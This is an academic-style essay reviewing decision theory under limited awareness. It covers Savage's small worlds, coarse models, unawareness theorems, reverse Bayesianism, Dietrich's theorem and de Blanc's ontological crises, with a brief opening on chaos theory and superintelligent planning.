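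Another objection from the LessWrong debate is that if chaos is common and planning requires prediction, humans should not be able to plan either, yet they do. Heninger and Johnson could answer that humans have already found most of the predictable patterns in the world, leaving little for a superintelligence to exploit. But chaos theory doesn't establish how many patterns remain to be found.

Heninger and Johnson concede much of this in AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). People can sometimes engineer the chaos out of a system, or choose which chaotic pattern it follows, so not all chaotic systems are truly unpredictable. They also discuss Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that intelligence matters less for long-term goals. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament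 and chief executives. Heninger and Johnson agree that extra intelligence may bring smaller gains in such jobs, but they doubt that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain would make people harder to manipulate. Whether it would depends on what the manipulator wants. Predicting someone's exact words next week may be impossible, but a fraudster needs only a signature and can adjust the story whenever the victim hesitates. Heninger and Johnson suggest checking how far people have succeeded in brainwashing one another, but they had not checked this themselves.

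A chaotic system amplifies every nudge unless another agent cancels it. The claim by some participants in the debate that an agent can steer such a system with arbitrarily weak influence therefore assumes that nobody else is steering. Suppose one agent holds the fish population near 0.75 while a second secretly adds a few fish, hoping that the effect will double every year. The first agent measures the population, including the extra fish, and cancels the whole deviation. A year later, the second agent's nudge has almost no effect, even though the first agent never knew about it and may be far less intelligent. To have a lasting effect, the second agent would have to intervene repeatedly, overpower the first agent's nudges or interfere with its measurements.

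The dispute resumed with *Applications of Chaos* (2024), a post written with Hastings Greer. It argues that chaos theory is useful for showing that a project cannot work. Nobody can be certain that a physical system is chaotic, but if the equations behind a proposed solution are chaotic, reality is unlikely to be simpler. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one commenter cited the pinball essay as a false proof that humans cannot get high scores. Another replied that the essay claimed only that nobody can predict more than 12 bounces. The essay supports both readings, since it proves a limit on prediction but introduces it as a limit on skill. Its calculation is a good reason to reject a launcher that is supposed to keep the ball between the disks for twenty bounces, but not to reject a magnet that corrects the ball's path after each bounce.

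## State spaces that leave things out

An agent that holds a fish population near its target can correct errors in its measurements, and even in its equations, because its model has a variable for the population. But if a parasite makes the fish inedible and the model has no variable for parasites, the agent will keep the population at 0.75 and count every year as a success. Expected-utility theory normally rules out such omissions by assuming that the agent's list of states is complete.

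### Small worlds

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defines a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". An agent that knew the true state would know the consequence of every act. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten:

| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
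|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

A cook who doesn't know whether one rotten egg would ruin an omelet can't specify the consequence of adding one. Savage's solution is to use four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is good or rotten and whether a rotten egg would ruin the omelet. He thinks any ignorance about consequences can be turned into ignorance about states in this way.

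The remedy makes the model larger each time. Savage calls a model a small world if it leaves out some distinctions made in a larger one. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen needs two states, good and rotten, while a model of the whole dozen has 4,096. "The brown egg is rotten" is one state in the small world and a set of 2,048 states in the larger one. Savage says that using the larger world does no harm in principle, but he objects to using the entire history of the universe as the model for every decision, because such a world is too vague to define.

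A state space that left nothing out would be impossible to use. Savage sums up his theory in the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its extreme, the proverb would require a person to choose one detailed policy for the rest of their life, covering every contingency. He calls that "utterly ridiculous", because nobody could do it even for a picnic or a game of chess. People have to confine their attention to a world small enough to plan in. Savage offers no criteria for choosing one and believes the choice depends on judgement and experience.

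Ken Binmore, in *Making decisions in large worlds*, sees this as a limit on the theory itself. He calls a world small if an agent can always plan for every contingency before acting, and large if the agent cannot. He concludes that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in small worlds and that rational choice in large ones needs something else. Savage's text also allows a weaker reading. He calls the task of making a complete plan ridiculous, but his remark that larger worlds do no harm suggests that the axioms would still suit an agent who could make one. Real agents cannot, and on either reading they can trust a calculation in a small world only if what they left out would not change the decision.

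### When a coarse model is safe

Suppose an agent is choosing between two stoves. Stove A warms the room with probability 0.9 and stove B with probability 0.8. A warm room has a utility of 10 and a cold room 0, so A has an expected utility of 9 and B has 8, and the agent chooses A.

The model leaves out gas. When stove A warms the room, it also leaks gas with probability 0.3, and a warm room full of gas has a total utility of −20. Stove B never leaks. A warm room is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average if A produced it, and 10 if B did:

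| | Stove A | Stove B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warm room | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Average utility of a warm room | 1 | 10 |
| Expected utility without gas in the model | 9 | 8 |
| Expected utility with gas in the model | 0.9 | 8 |

The agent should choose B. The error in the coarse model is large here, but a much rarer leak would also reverse the choice. If A leaks with probability q when it warms the room, A is worth 9 − 27q, which is less than 8 whenever q is above 1/27, or about 4%.

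A coarse model gives every act its correct expected utility if, for each coarse consequence c,

u(c) = Σ p(f | c, a) u(f) for every act a that can lead to c,

where the sum runs over the finer versions f of the consequence. In other words, the utility of c must equal the expected utility of its finer versions, whichever act led to it. No single number for "warm room" can satisfy this condition for the two stoves, because it would have to be both 1 and 10. An agent with a coarse instrument can do the averaging itself, since its model contains the finer states, but an agent with a coarse model has only the number u(c).

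If both stoves leaked with probability 0.3 whenever they warmed the room, a warm room would have an expected utility of 1 with either stove. A model without gas would then be exactly right if it assigned a warm room a utility of 1. If it assigned 10 instead, it would still rank the stoves correctly but could misrank them against other options. For example, it would rate stove A at 9, above a blanket with a sure utility of 5, even though the stove is worth only 0.9.

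Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, give conditions under which the best choice in a small world is also part of the best plan in the large one. Let v be the utility of what the agent considers and w the utility of what it overlooks. The conditions are that the agent's choice affects v but not w, that the events it considers are independent of those it overlooks, and that total utility has the form

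u = v + w + kvw,

where k is a constant for which 1 + kv and 1 + kw are always positive. If k is 0, the overlooked part adds the same expected amount to every option, and independence is not even necessary. Otherwise 1 + ku = (1 + kv)(1 + kw), so the overlooked part multiplies 1 + kv by the same positive factor on average, whatever the agent chooses. In both cases the ranking of the options stays the same.

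Grant and Quiggin give an example of such a utility function for money. It has constant absolute risk aversion, which means that a person's attitude to a bet does not depend on their other wealth. Suppose a homeowner's utility for a gain of c thousand dollars is 1 − exp(−c/100), where c is negative for losses. A flood has a probability of 0.1 and would cost $100,000. The homeowner should pay at most about $15,900 for full insurance, so they should refuse a $20,000 policy.

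The homeowner has overlooked a 0.1 probability of losing their job, which would cost another $100,000. If the job loss is independent of the flood, the most they should pay for insurance is still $15,900, and they were right to refuse it. If they would lose the job because the flood closed their employer's business, the most they should pay rises to about $33,500 and refusing was a mistake, because the flood would come when they could least afford the damage.

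The stove example violates a different condition, since the choice of stove affects the overlooked leak. But neither the homeowner nor the stove's owner could have checked whether the conditions held, because the conditions concern events that the agent has not thought of. Only a better-informed observer, or the agent in hindsight, can apply them.

### States built from acts and consequences

Savage takes the list of states as given. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, builds it from the acts and their possible consequences. Each state is a function that assigns one consequence to each act. If the acts are lighting stove A and lighting stove B, and the consequences are a warm room and a cold room, there are four states: both stoves would warm the room, only A would, only B would, or neither would.

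If there are n acts and m consequences, there are mⁿ states, apart from any that the agent considers impossible. Adding "warm with a gas leak" to the consequences raises the number for two stoves from 4 to 9, and a third stove raises it to 27. With ten acts and ten consequences there are ten billion. A new act splits each old state into several, while a new consequence creates states that were not part of any old one. (How an agent should then revise its beliefs and utilities is a matter for the next section.)

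Karni applies this method to the omelet and gets two states that Savage's table lacks. In one, the egg would appear rotten if broken into the bowl but good if broken into the saucer, and in the other the reverse. Savage excluded these states by assuming that inspection is infallible, whereas Karni prefers to let the cook decide whether they are possible. But Karni also merges "one good egg wasted" with "five-egg omelet" in the bottom row, because a cook who throws the egg away unopened cannot tell whether it was good. A cook who minds wasting good eggs, even unknowingly, would have to object to this merger, as Alice would object if someone told her that a ship's unobservable fate could not matter to her.

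A state that specifies the outcome of every available act is never fully observable, because an agent can perform only one of those acts. In Karni's example, a patient who has surgery at Johns Hopkins will never find out how it would have gone at the Mayo Clinic. The result of the surgery only narrows the possibilities to a set of states.

The method doesn't guarantee a complete model either. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, points out that the resulting space is still a small world in Savage's sense, because it depends on which acts and consequences someone thought to list. An agent that has never thought of gas will build four states for the two stoves instead of nine, with no sign that any are missing.

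A missing state can also make a coherent person look incoherent. Schipper illustrates this with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". With one state for each colour, no probabilities fit both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than green and the second implies the reverse. But suppose someone thinks the urn also contains one brown ball, and that drawing it would win the bets on red and on "green or blue". If there are 30 balls of each other colour, the bets on red and green are worth about $34 and $33, and those on "green or blue" and "red or blue" about $67 and $66. Both choices then maximise expected utility. Schipper claims only that an observer who leaves out such a state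 can't be sure that people who choose this way are violating the axioms, not that people do reason this way.

Schipper's main complaint is that Savage's theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every act, meaning every function from states to consequences, not only over things it can do. When the model of the two stoves leaves out gas, there are 16 acts. One of them assigns a warm room to every state, including the state in which neither stove would warm it. Schipper calls an act incoherent if it assigns to some state a consequence that no available act could produce there. Only four of the 16 are coherent: using A, using B, getting a warm room if either stove would provide one, and getting a warm room only if both would. With gas in the model, 64 of the 19,683 acts are coherent.

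Every constant act, which has the same consequence in all states, is incoherent. This is awkward for theories like Savage's, which use constant acts to measure how much the agent values each consequence.

Schipper considers three remedies and finds them all unsatisfactory. Theorists could drop the states in which both stoves work or both fail, but this assumes, without evidence from the agent's choices, that the agent considers those states impossible. They could ask the agent about coherent acts only, but choices among four acts reveal far less about its beliefs than choices among 16. Or they could ask about incoherent acts anyway, since people sometimes sign contradictory contracts, but it is unclear how to set up such choices or interpret them. These are difficulties for theorists who want to derive an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences; an agent that already has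 both can choose a stove without considering any of these acts.

### What an unaware agent can know

An agent that has never thought of gas leaks is unaware of them, which is different from being uncertain about them. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Economists hoped to represent unawareness in an ordinary state space by relaxing the usual assumptions about knowledge. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, prove that this fails under assumptions most models make.

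An event E is a set of states. Let K(E) be the set of states in which the agent knows that E is true, and U(E) the set of states in which it is unaware of E. Dekel and colleagues impose three axioms on unawareness:

- An agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- The agent never knows that it is unaware of E.
- An agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

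U(E) is the event that the agent is unaware of E. Suppose that an agent unaware of E is also unaware of U(E), that an agent unaware of an event does not know that it does not know that event, and that the agent does not know U(E) in any state. Necessitation is the further assumption that the agent always knows that one of the states in the model obtains. Since "the agent does not know U(E)" is true in every state, it is the same event as "one of the states obtains", so the agent always knows it. But if the agent were unaware of E, it would also be unaware of U(E), and so would not know that it does not know U(E). Under these assumptions, therefore, the agent cannot be unaware of anything.

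Giving up necessitation is not enough, because most models also assume that an agent that knows E knows everything E implies. Every event implies that one of the states obtains, so an agent that knew any event would also know this. By the argument above, an unaware agent does not know it, and would therefore know nothing at all.

Dekel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Dr Watson. The dog barks if a man breaks into the house, and the cat howls if a dog breaks in. Holmes hears neither and concludes that there was no intruder. Watson doesn't notice the silence and still considers all three states possible. In the state without an intruder, he does not know that a man broke in, and does not know that he does not know, so he seems unaware of the possibility. But if unawareness means lacking knowledge at every such level, the absurd result is that Watson is aware of exactly what he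 is unaware of.

Another theorem uses a weaker assumption than necessitation, namely that an agent aware of a proposition knows simple tautologies about it, such as that it implies itself. Dekel and colleagues trace the impossibility to two features of standard models. First, all the states are real possibilities, not just parts of the agent's picture of the world. Second, whether the agent knows a fact depends only on the set of states in which the fact is true. "The room is warm" and "the room is warm, and gas either leaks or does not" are true in the same states, so a standard model treats them as the same fact. But someone who has never thought of gas may know that the room is warm without having considered the second statement.

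Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, avoid the result by using several state spaces instead of one. The poorer spaces describe the world in a smaller vocabulary, and an agent unaware of gas reasons in a space whose states leave gas out. Others defend the single space. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that unaware agents violate necessitation, so theorists cannot assume it to rule such agents out, and proposes a revised version compatible with unawareness. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, distinguish three notions of awareness and argue that standard models may fail for one but can represent the other two.

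The theorem concerns what an agent knows, and it does not rule out a utility function for an unaware agent. An agent that has never thought of gas will choose the same stove as one that gives leaks zero probability. The second agent could tell us that it believes there is no leak, while the first would have no opinion.

An agent may also suspect that it has overlooked something without knowing what. It could add a catch-all state for "something else", which the economist G. L. S. Shackle called a residual hypothesis. *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (Svetlova and van Elst, 2012) reports that Shackle doubted probability theory could accommodate such a hypothesis. An agent can assign it a probability, at least in simple cases. Under a rule from Augustus De Morgan that Schipper discusses, an agent that has made 19 observations assigns a probability of 1/20 to the next one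 being of a kind it has never seen.

It is harder to give the catch-all a utility. Suppose a warm room has utility 10 and a cold room has utility 0. Stove A warms the room with probability 0.8, leaves it cold with probability 0.1, and does something unforeseen with probability 0.1. Stove B warms the room with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it cold. If the unforeseen result has utility x, A has expected utility 8 + 0.1x and B has expected utility 8. To choose between them, the agent has to decide whether something it cannot describe would be better or worse than a cold room.

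### Utility without complete states

In the 1960s, Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a version of decision theory in which both probability and utility attach to propositions. "It will rain", "stove A will warm the room" and "I will use stove A" are all propositions, and the agent can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". If X and Y cannot both be true, and at least one has a positive probability, then

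U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If the agent uses stove A, the room has a 0.63 probability of being warm without gas and a 0.27 probability of being warm with gas. The value of "stove A warms the room" is therefore (0.63 × 10 − 0.27 × 20)/0.9 = 1, as before. "Stove B warms the room" is a different proposition and can keep its value of 10.

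Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, states the corresponding condition on preferences: if an agent prefers X to Y, and the two are incompatible, then "X or Y" ranks between them. This condition does not require a complete description of the world. Bolker's axioms exclude one, because they assume that the agent can divide every possible proposition into more specific ones. An ordinary model with states can still supply the values, because the expected utility of the states in which a proposition is true satisfies the averaging formula.

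Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) argue in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* that this theory suits agents that are part of the world they reason about. The agent can assign probabilities to its own acts, which Savage keeps separate from states. It also doesn't have to rank acts it considers impossible, such as one that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien invasion if it doesn't. Schipper's incoherent acts therefore never arise.

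The drawback is that preferences no longer determine a unique probability. Suppose an agent values heads at 1 and tails at −1 and considers them equally likely. If we replace each probability P with P(1 + U/2) and each utility U with U/(1 + U/2), heads has a probability of 0.75 and a utility of 2/3, while tails has a probability of 0.25 and a utility of −2. The average is still 0 and every proposition keeps its rank, so we cannot tell from the agent's preferences whether it considers the coin fair. Herrmann and colleagues note that extra conditions restore uniqueness, such as unbounded utilities or separate judgements about which propositions are more probable. Savage gets a unique probability from preferences alone, but only by including preferences about acts that the agent could never perform.

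In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) uses the theory to argue against a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, a utility function takes complete physical descriptions of the universe as its input, and a computer could calculate its value to any desired accuracy. Demski objects that agents do not start with such descriptions. If an agent values beauty and the universe consists of quarks, the function would have to detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks. An agent that assigns utilities to propositions can think about both tables and quarks, and needs to evaluate only the propositions it considers.

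Demski also argues that the view excludes some coherent preferences. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the history day by day will search forever if the agent never presses the button, so the utility function is not computable. The agent may still be able to compute expected utilities, though. For example, it might initially assign a probability of 1/2 to never pressing the button and 1/2 × 2⁻ⁿ to first pressing it on day n. Its expected utility is then 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a press and about −7.8 after three. Pressing the button immediately gives a utility of 10, so the agent should do that.

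Kosoy, whose work on hidden rewards appeared earlier, is unconvinced by this example. If whether the button is pressed depends on whether a randomly chosen program halts, the probability of a press is uncomputable, and valuing propositions does not help. Utilities like this one are also discontinuous, so some problems involving them have no best policy, as with the button whose value rises the longer the agent waits. Demski wants a theory that covers any coherent preference humans might have, while Kosoy would rather understand the computable case first.

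Kosoy agrees that defining utility over fundamental physics is a real problem, but thinks Jeffrey and Bolker only hint at a solution. They do not specify the language of the propositions or how the agent should revise the propositions' values after an observation. Demski hopes that logical induction, a theory of reasoning under limited computation, can supply what is missing, but has not shown that it does. Kosoy would instead keep the utility function and define it over whatever the agent cares about, such as people or paperclips. The agent would then learn physics as a more detailed account of how those things behave. Demski doubts that human values have such a fixed vocabulary, since people can always add details to a world they imagine and often switch between ways of describing it. In the discussion that followed, he conceded that his post had shown only that a plausible alternative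 exists, and had not made a strong case against utility functions in general.

The Jeffrey-Bolker theory allows an agent to use a coarse model, but it does not make the model correct. An agent that has never thought of gas could value "stove A warms the room" at 10 and satisfy every axiom. If it later divides that proposition into a warm room with gas and a warm room without gas, and values them at −20 and 10, then with the probabilities above the averaging formula gives the original proposition a value of 1 instead of 10. The agent must change at least one of these values or probabilities, but the formula does not determine which.

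## Keeping a goal when the model of the world changes

An agent can keep the same utility function as it learns only if the possible states and outcomes stay the same too. When the owner of stove A first thinks of gas, the outcome "warm room" splits into "warm room with gas" and "warm room without gas". The old utility function has no value for either, so the owner needs a new one. If the owner gives the room with gas a utility of −20, most of us would say that the goal hasn't changed, but the old function gives no basis for that judgment.

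### Finer distinctions and new possibilities

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, distinguish two ways in which awareness can grow, expansion and refinement. In their example, a tenant wondering whether to buy a flat at first considers only whether the rent on the present one will rise. Awareness expands when the tenant realises that the landlord might sell it, which is incompatible with every possibility considered so far. It is refined when the tenant later hears that interest rates might go up, which matters to a buyer. Each possibility that involves buying then splits into one with higher rates and one without. In Karni's construction of states from acts and consequences, a new consequence expands the list of states and a new act refines it.

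Steele and Stefánsson argue against always treating an expansion as the refinement of a catch-all state that was in the model from the start. To include such a state, the agent would have to conceive of everything it has not thought of, and some agents don't suspect that anything is missing.

Expansion leaves the old outcomes in place, so the agent can keep their utilities and only has to value the new ones, whereas refinement removes the outcome that had a utility.

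### Reverse Bayesianism

Ordinary Bayesian learning rules out some possibilities and shares their probability among the rest, in proportion to what each already had. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, run this process backwards. New states take probability from the old ones in proportion, so for any two old states s and t that the agent considered possible,

p′(s)/p′(t) = p(s)/p(t),

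where p is the agent's probability before its awareness grows and p′ its probability afterwards. Here is how a tenant might apply the rule:

| | At first | After thinking of a sale | After the landlord rules out a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rent rises | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| The rent stays the same | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| The rent falls | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| The landlord sells | Not considered | 0.20 | 0 |

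The tenant gives a sale a probability of 0.2 and divides the other 0.8 among the old events in the ratio 5:3:2. If the landlord rules out a sale, ordinary Bayesian learning restores the original probabilities. The rule doesn't determine the 0.2 assigned to a sale, but Karni and Vierø answer that standard Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's initial probabilities either.

They derive the rule from axioms about choice. Suppose one bet gives the tenant a prize with a utility of 3 if the rent rises, another gives a prize with a utility of 5 if it stays the same, and both give 0 otherwise. At first both bets are worth 1.5, so the tenant is indifferent. Then the tenant realizes that the landlord might sell, in which case both bets give 0. One of the axioms requires the tenant to remain indifferent between acts that differ only in old states. Therefore 3p′(rises) = 5p′(stays the same), and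 the ratio of the two probabilities is still 5:3.

Another axiom requires the agent to keep its ranking of lotteries that have known probabilities and only old consequences. The new utility function can therefore give every old consequence the same utility as before. In this framework, the agent keeps its goal when its model of the world expands, although it still has to assign utilities to any new consequences.

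For refinement, the rule applies to the groups of states that replace the old ones. The old states covered every possibility, so each group must have the same total probability as the state it replaces. If a rent rise had a probability of 0.5, the new states could be a rent rise with higher interest rates at 0.35 and a rent rise without them at 0.15, but not 0.3 and 0.1.

Karni and Vierø also apply the rule to states that an agent had conceived of but thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, unaware that the mosquitoes breeding there spread yellow fever. Someone who had given that connection a probability of zero could never raise that probability by ordinary Bayesian learning. Under the reverse rule, the connection can gain probability, and the states that were already possible keep the same probabilities relative to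 one another.

### When the old ratios should change

Preserving the ratios is plausible only if the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones. Suppose a tenant thinks a rent rise and no rise are equally likely, and then sees a surveyor in the hall. The chance of seeing one is 0.3 if a rise is coming, because landlords often renovate first, and 0.03 if not. The tenant now gives a rise a probability of 0.3/0.33 = 0.91.

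The tenant then realizes that insurers also send surveyors. If they do so with probability 0.2 whether or not the rent will rise, the chance of seeing a surveyor is 0.44 if a rise is coming and 0.22 if not. The ratio between these chances has fallen from 10:1 to about 2:1, so the probability of a rise should be about 0.66, even though the tenant has only drawn a finer distinction.

A defender of the rule could tell the tenant to go back to the probabilities from before the surveyor's visit, apply the rule to those, and only then take the visit into account. Thinking of insurers doesn't change the original ratio of 1:1. This works only for an agent that remembers its evidence separately from the conclusions it drew. An agent that keeps only its belief state loses nothing while its model is correct, but it no longer has the history it would need to start again with a better model.

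Expansion can also change the ratios when news prompts it. A tenant who hears that the landlord is in debt may think of a sale for the first time, but the debt also makes a rent rise more likely relative to a fall. A defender of the rule can say that the tenant has both learnt a fact and thought of a new possibility, and that the rule covers only the second change. But people often do both at once, and then the rule alone doesn't tell them what to believe.

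Steele and Stefánsson conclude from their own counterexamples that reverse Bayesianism cannot be a general requirement of rationality. They also mention a weaker reading, in which rules of this type describe what it means for an agent's probabilities to remain stable. On that reading, the tenant whose probability drops from 0.91 to 0.66 has unstable probabilities but need not be irrational.

### Dietrich's theorem

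Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, allows an agent's awareness of both states and outcomes to change, and to shrink as well as grow. A planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant might overlook tsunamis altogether, or might think of a tsunami without distinguishing the directions it could come from. In each context the agent has its own list of states, its own list of outcomes and its own preferences. Six axioms, modelled on Savage's, connect them:

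1. In every context, the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.
2. The agent's preference between two acts depends only on the states in which they differ. If they differ only when it rains, it doesn't matter whether the agent has one state for dry weather or 17.
3. The agent ranks outcomes the same way whichever event it supposes has occurred, ignoring events it considers impossible.
4. Which of two events the agent would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prizes, or on which outcomes it is aware of.
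5. In every context, the agent prefers some act to another.
6. The agent can add chance events, such as coin tosses, to its states without disturbing its other preferences, and can use them to divide the possibilities as finely as it likes.

The last axiom replaces a demanding axiom of Savage's, which implies that the agent always has infinitely many states. Dietrich's agent may have only a few states at any time, as long as it could add more. Dietrich also assumes that any list of outcomes the agent might have can occur with any list of states it might have.

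The theorem states that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent maximises expected utility in every context and revises its utilities and probabilities by three rules. First, the utilities of outcomes that appear in both contexts change only by an increasing affine transformation,

u′(x) = a · u(x) + b, with a greater than 0.

Second, events made up of states that appear in both contexts keep the same relative probabilities. Third, enough chance events keep the same probability in every context. For instance, ten tosses of a fair coin divide the possibilities into 1,024 parts, each with a probability of 1/1,024 whenever the agent thinks of them.

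Such a transformation changes only the zero point and the unit of the scale. The traveller from the earlier example gives Amsterdam a utility of 0, Bangkok 0.75 and Cardiff 1. After learning of other cities, the traveller might give them utilities of 20, 50 and 60, which equal 20 + 40u, where u is the old utility. If Bangkok's utility became 40 instead, the traveller would no longer be indifferent between Bangkok and the lottery over the other two cities, which would break the rule. If only two outcomes survive, the rule requires only that they keep their order.

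The second rule resembles reverse Bayesianism but permits more changes in belief. In the surveyor example, both of the tenant's old states split, so neither survives and the rule sets no limit on how far the probability of a rise can fall. In Dietrich's example, someone thinks war between two countries is likely until they consider how it would start. Each country seems unlikely to attack, so they come to think war is unlikely. Karni and Vierø would require the two ways of starting a war to have the same total probability as "war" had before. Dietrich's axioms let the total change, which allows the tenant's change in belief but also allows an agent's beliefs to depend on the wording of a question.

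Dietrich emphasises that an agent may have to revise its utilities as well as its probabilities, because no single list of utilities need fit every context. Suppose our traveller only ever has three cities in mind:

| Cities in mind | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Dakar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but Dakar | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | – |
| All but Cardiff | 0 | 0.75 | – | 1 |
| All but Bangkok | 0 | – | 0.5 | 1 |

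Any two rows share only two cities and rank them the same way, so the first rule holds. But no rescaling can make all the rows consistent, because the first two together imply that Cardiff and Dakar are equally good, while the last puts Dakar twice as far above Amsterdam as Cardiff is.

This cannot happen to an agent whose awareness only grows. Such an agent can rescale each new utility function to agree with the previous one on the outcomes they share. Once the agent splits an outcome, that outcome never comes back, so no later context can contradict an earlier one. The agent's goal is therefore fixed in the sense that all surviving outcomes keep their utilities.

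The rules do not connect the utility of an outcome with the utilities of the finer outcomes that replace it. When the stove's owner splits "warm room", "cold room" is the only old outcome left, and the owner could value the two kinds of warm room at −20 and 10, or at 20 and 30. Dietrich describes a stricter agent, which he calls classical, whose utility for a coarse outcome is always the expected utility of its finer versions. A classical owner would have valued a warm room from stove A at 1 before thinking of gas. Dietrich doubts that anyone could make such an evaluation without already having the finer concepts. If he is right, real owners can apply this standard only in hindsight, by judging that a warm room without gas always had a utility of 10.

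### Expecting to have missed something

An agent can expect its awareness to grow without knowing what it will become aware of. Steele and Stefánsson illustrate this with a conservationist considering releasing a moth to eat prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She hasn't considered that the moth might eat native plants, but she might know that plans like hers often have effects nobody foresaw. When Australians released such a moth in the 1920s, it did clear the cactus, but some other introductions went badly.

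To represent this, she can add a proposition such as "the moth does some other kind of harm". It stands for possibilities she thinks she may have left out, but it need not cover every way the world could be. If she later thinks of native plants, she refines this proposition. Steele and Stefánsson point out that nobody can anticipate a true expansion, because it adds something that no proposition in the agent's model covers.

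They accept that an unexpected growth in awareness can change an agent's beliefs radically and unpredictably, but argue that rationality constrains an agent that expects its awareness to grow. They defend a principle called Awareness Reflection with a Dutch book argument, in which someone who breaks a rule accepts bets that together are certain to lose money. Reflection principles in general require an agent's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later.

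Suppose the conservationist gives the moth a 0.9 chance of success, and a colleague will review the plan tomorrow. From experience, she expects such reviews to find an overlooked danger one time in three. If this one does, she will lower her probability to 0.6, and otherwise she will keep it at 0.9. Her expected probability after the review is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.8. By the reflection principle, she should lower her probability to 0.8 today, even though she can't yet name a danger.

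This constrains her probabilities but does not determine the utility of a danger she has yet to identify. Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's ends as given and leave aside cases in which an agent rationally drops a concept, as when a believer in homeopathy discovers that it has no physical effect and stops counting it as a treatment. If the agent's goal was about the dropped concept, the agent has nothing left to refine.

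### Ontological crises

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose whole model gives way to another. An agent that knows only classical physics might have to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it may have no variable that its utility function applies to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things that a model contains. An agent that cares only about its observations avoids the crisis, but de Blanc wants the agent to care about the world.

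His procedure compares how the two models behave. Both have finitely many hidden states and the same actions and observations. A map φ gives, for each new state t, a probability for every old state s that might correspond to it. The new utility is then the average of the old ones,

u₁(t) = Σ φ(s | t) u₀(s).

To find φ, the agent also needs a map ψ from old states to new ones. Suppose it translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the prediction back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. Corresponding states should also produce similar observations. Let T₀ and T₁ be the old and new transition probabilities for an action, and A₀ and A₁ the observation probabilities. The agent chooses φ and ψ to minimise

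Σ [D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where the sum runs over the actions and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

de Blanc tested this on a corridor that the agent believes has four squares. The agent can move left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best match de Blanc's program found, the resulting utilities, and what they would be if the agent had wanted to stand on the third square instead:

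| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The procedure gives the natural answer for de Blanc's own goal but a partly arbitrary one for the other goal. "The third square" might have meant the third from the left, which is now the middle square, or the one next to the right end, which is now the fourth. The procedure gives the fourth square full value and the middle square half. If something blocked the fourth square, the agent would consider the middle square exactly as good as a 50% chance of getting past the obstacle, although nothing in its original goal implies that trade-off.

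The search adds another arbitrary element. The program starts from random values and improves them step by step until no small change helps, and its runs ended at several different solutions. De Blanc reports the best of ten runs. An agent that ran the search only once might settle on a worse match and so pursue a different goal.

Some goals would have no reliable translation even with a perfect search. De Blanc requires the match to depend only on how the states behave, not on their names. Suppose the agent wants a coin in a sealed box to lie heads up, but which way the coin lies affects neither what the agent observes nor what its actions do. Matching the old "heads" with the new "tails" then scores as well as matching it with the new "heads". Kosoy's instrumental rewards depend only on what possible experiments would show, so they need no translation, but they also cannot express this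 goal.

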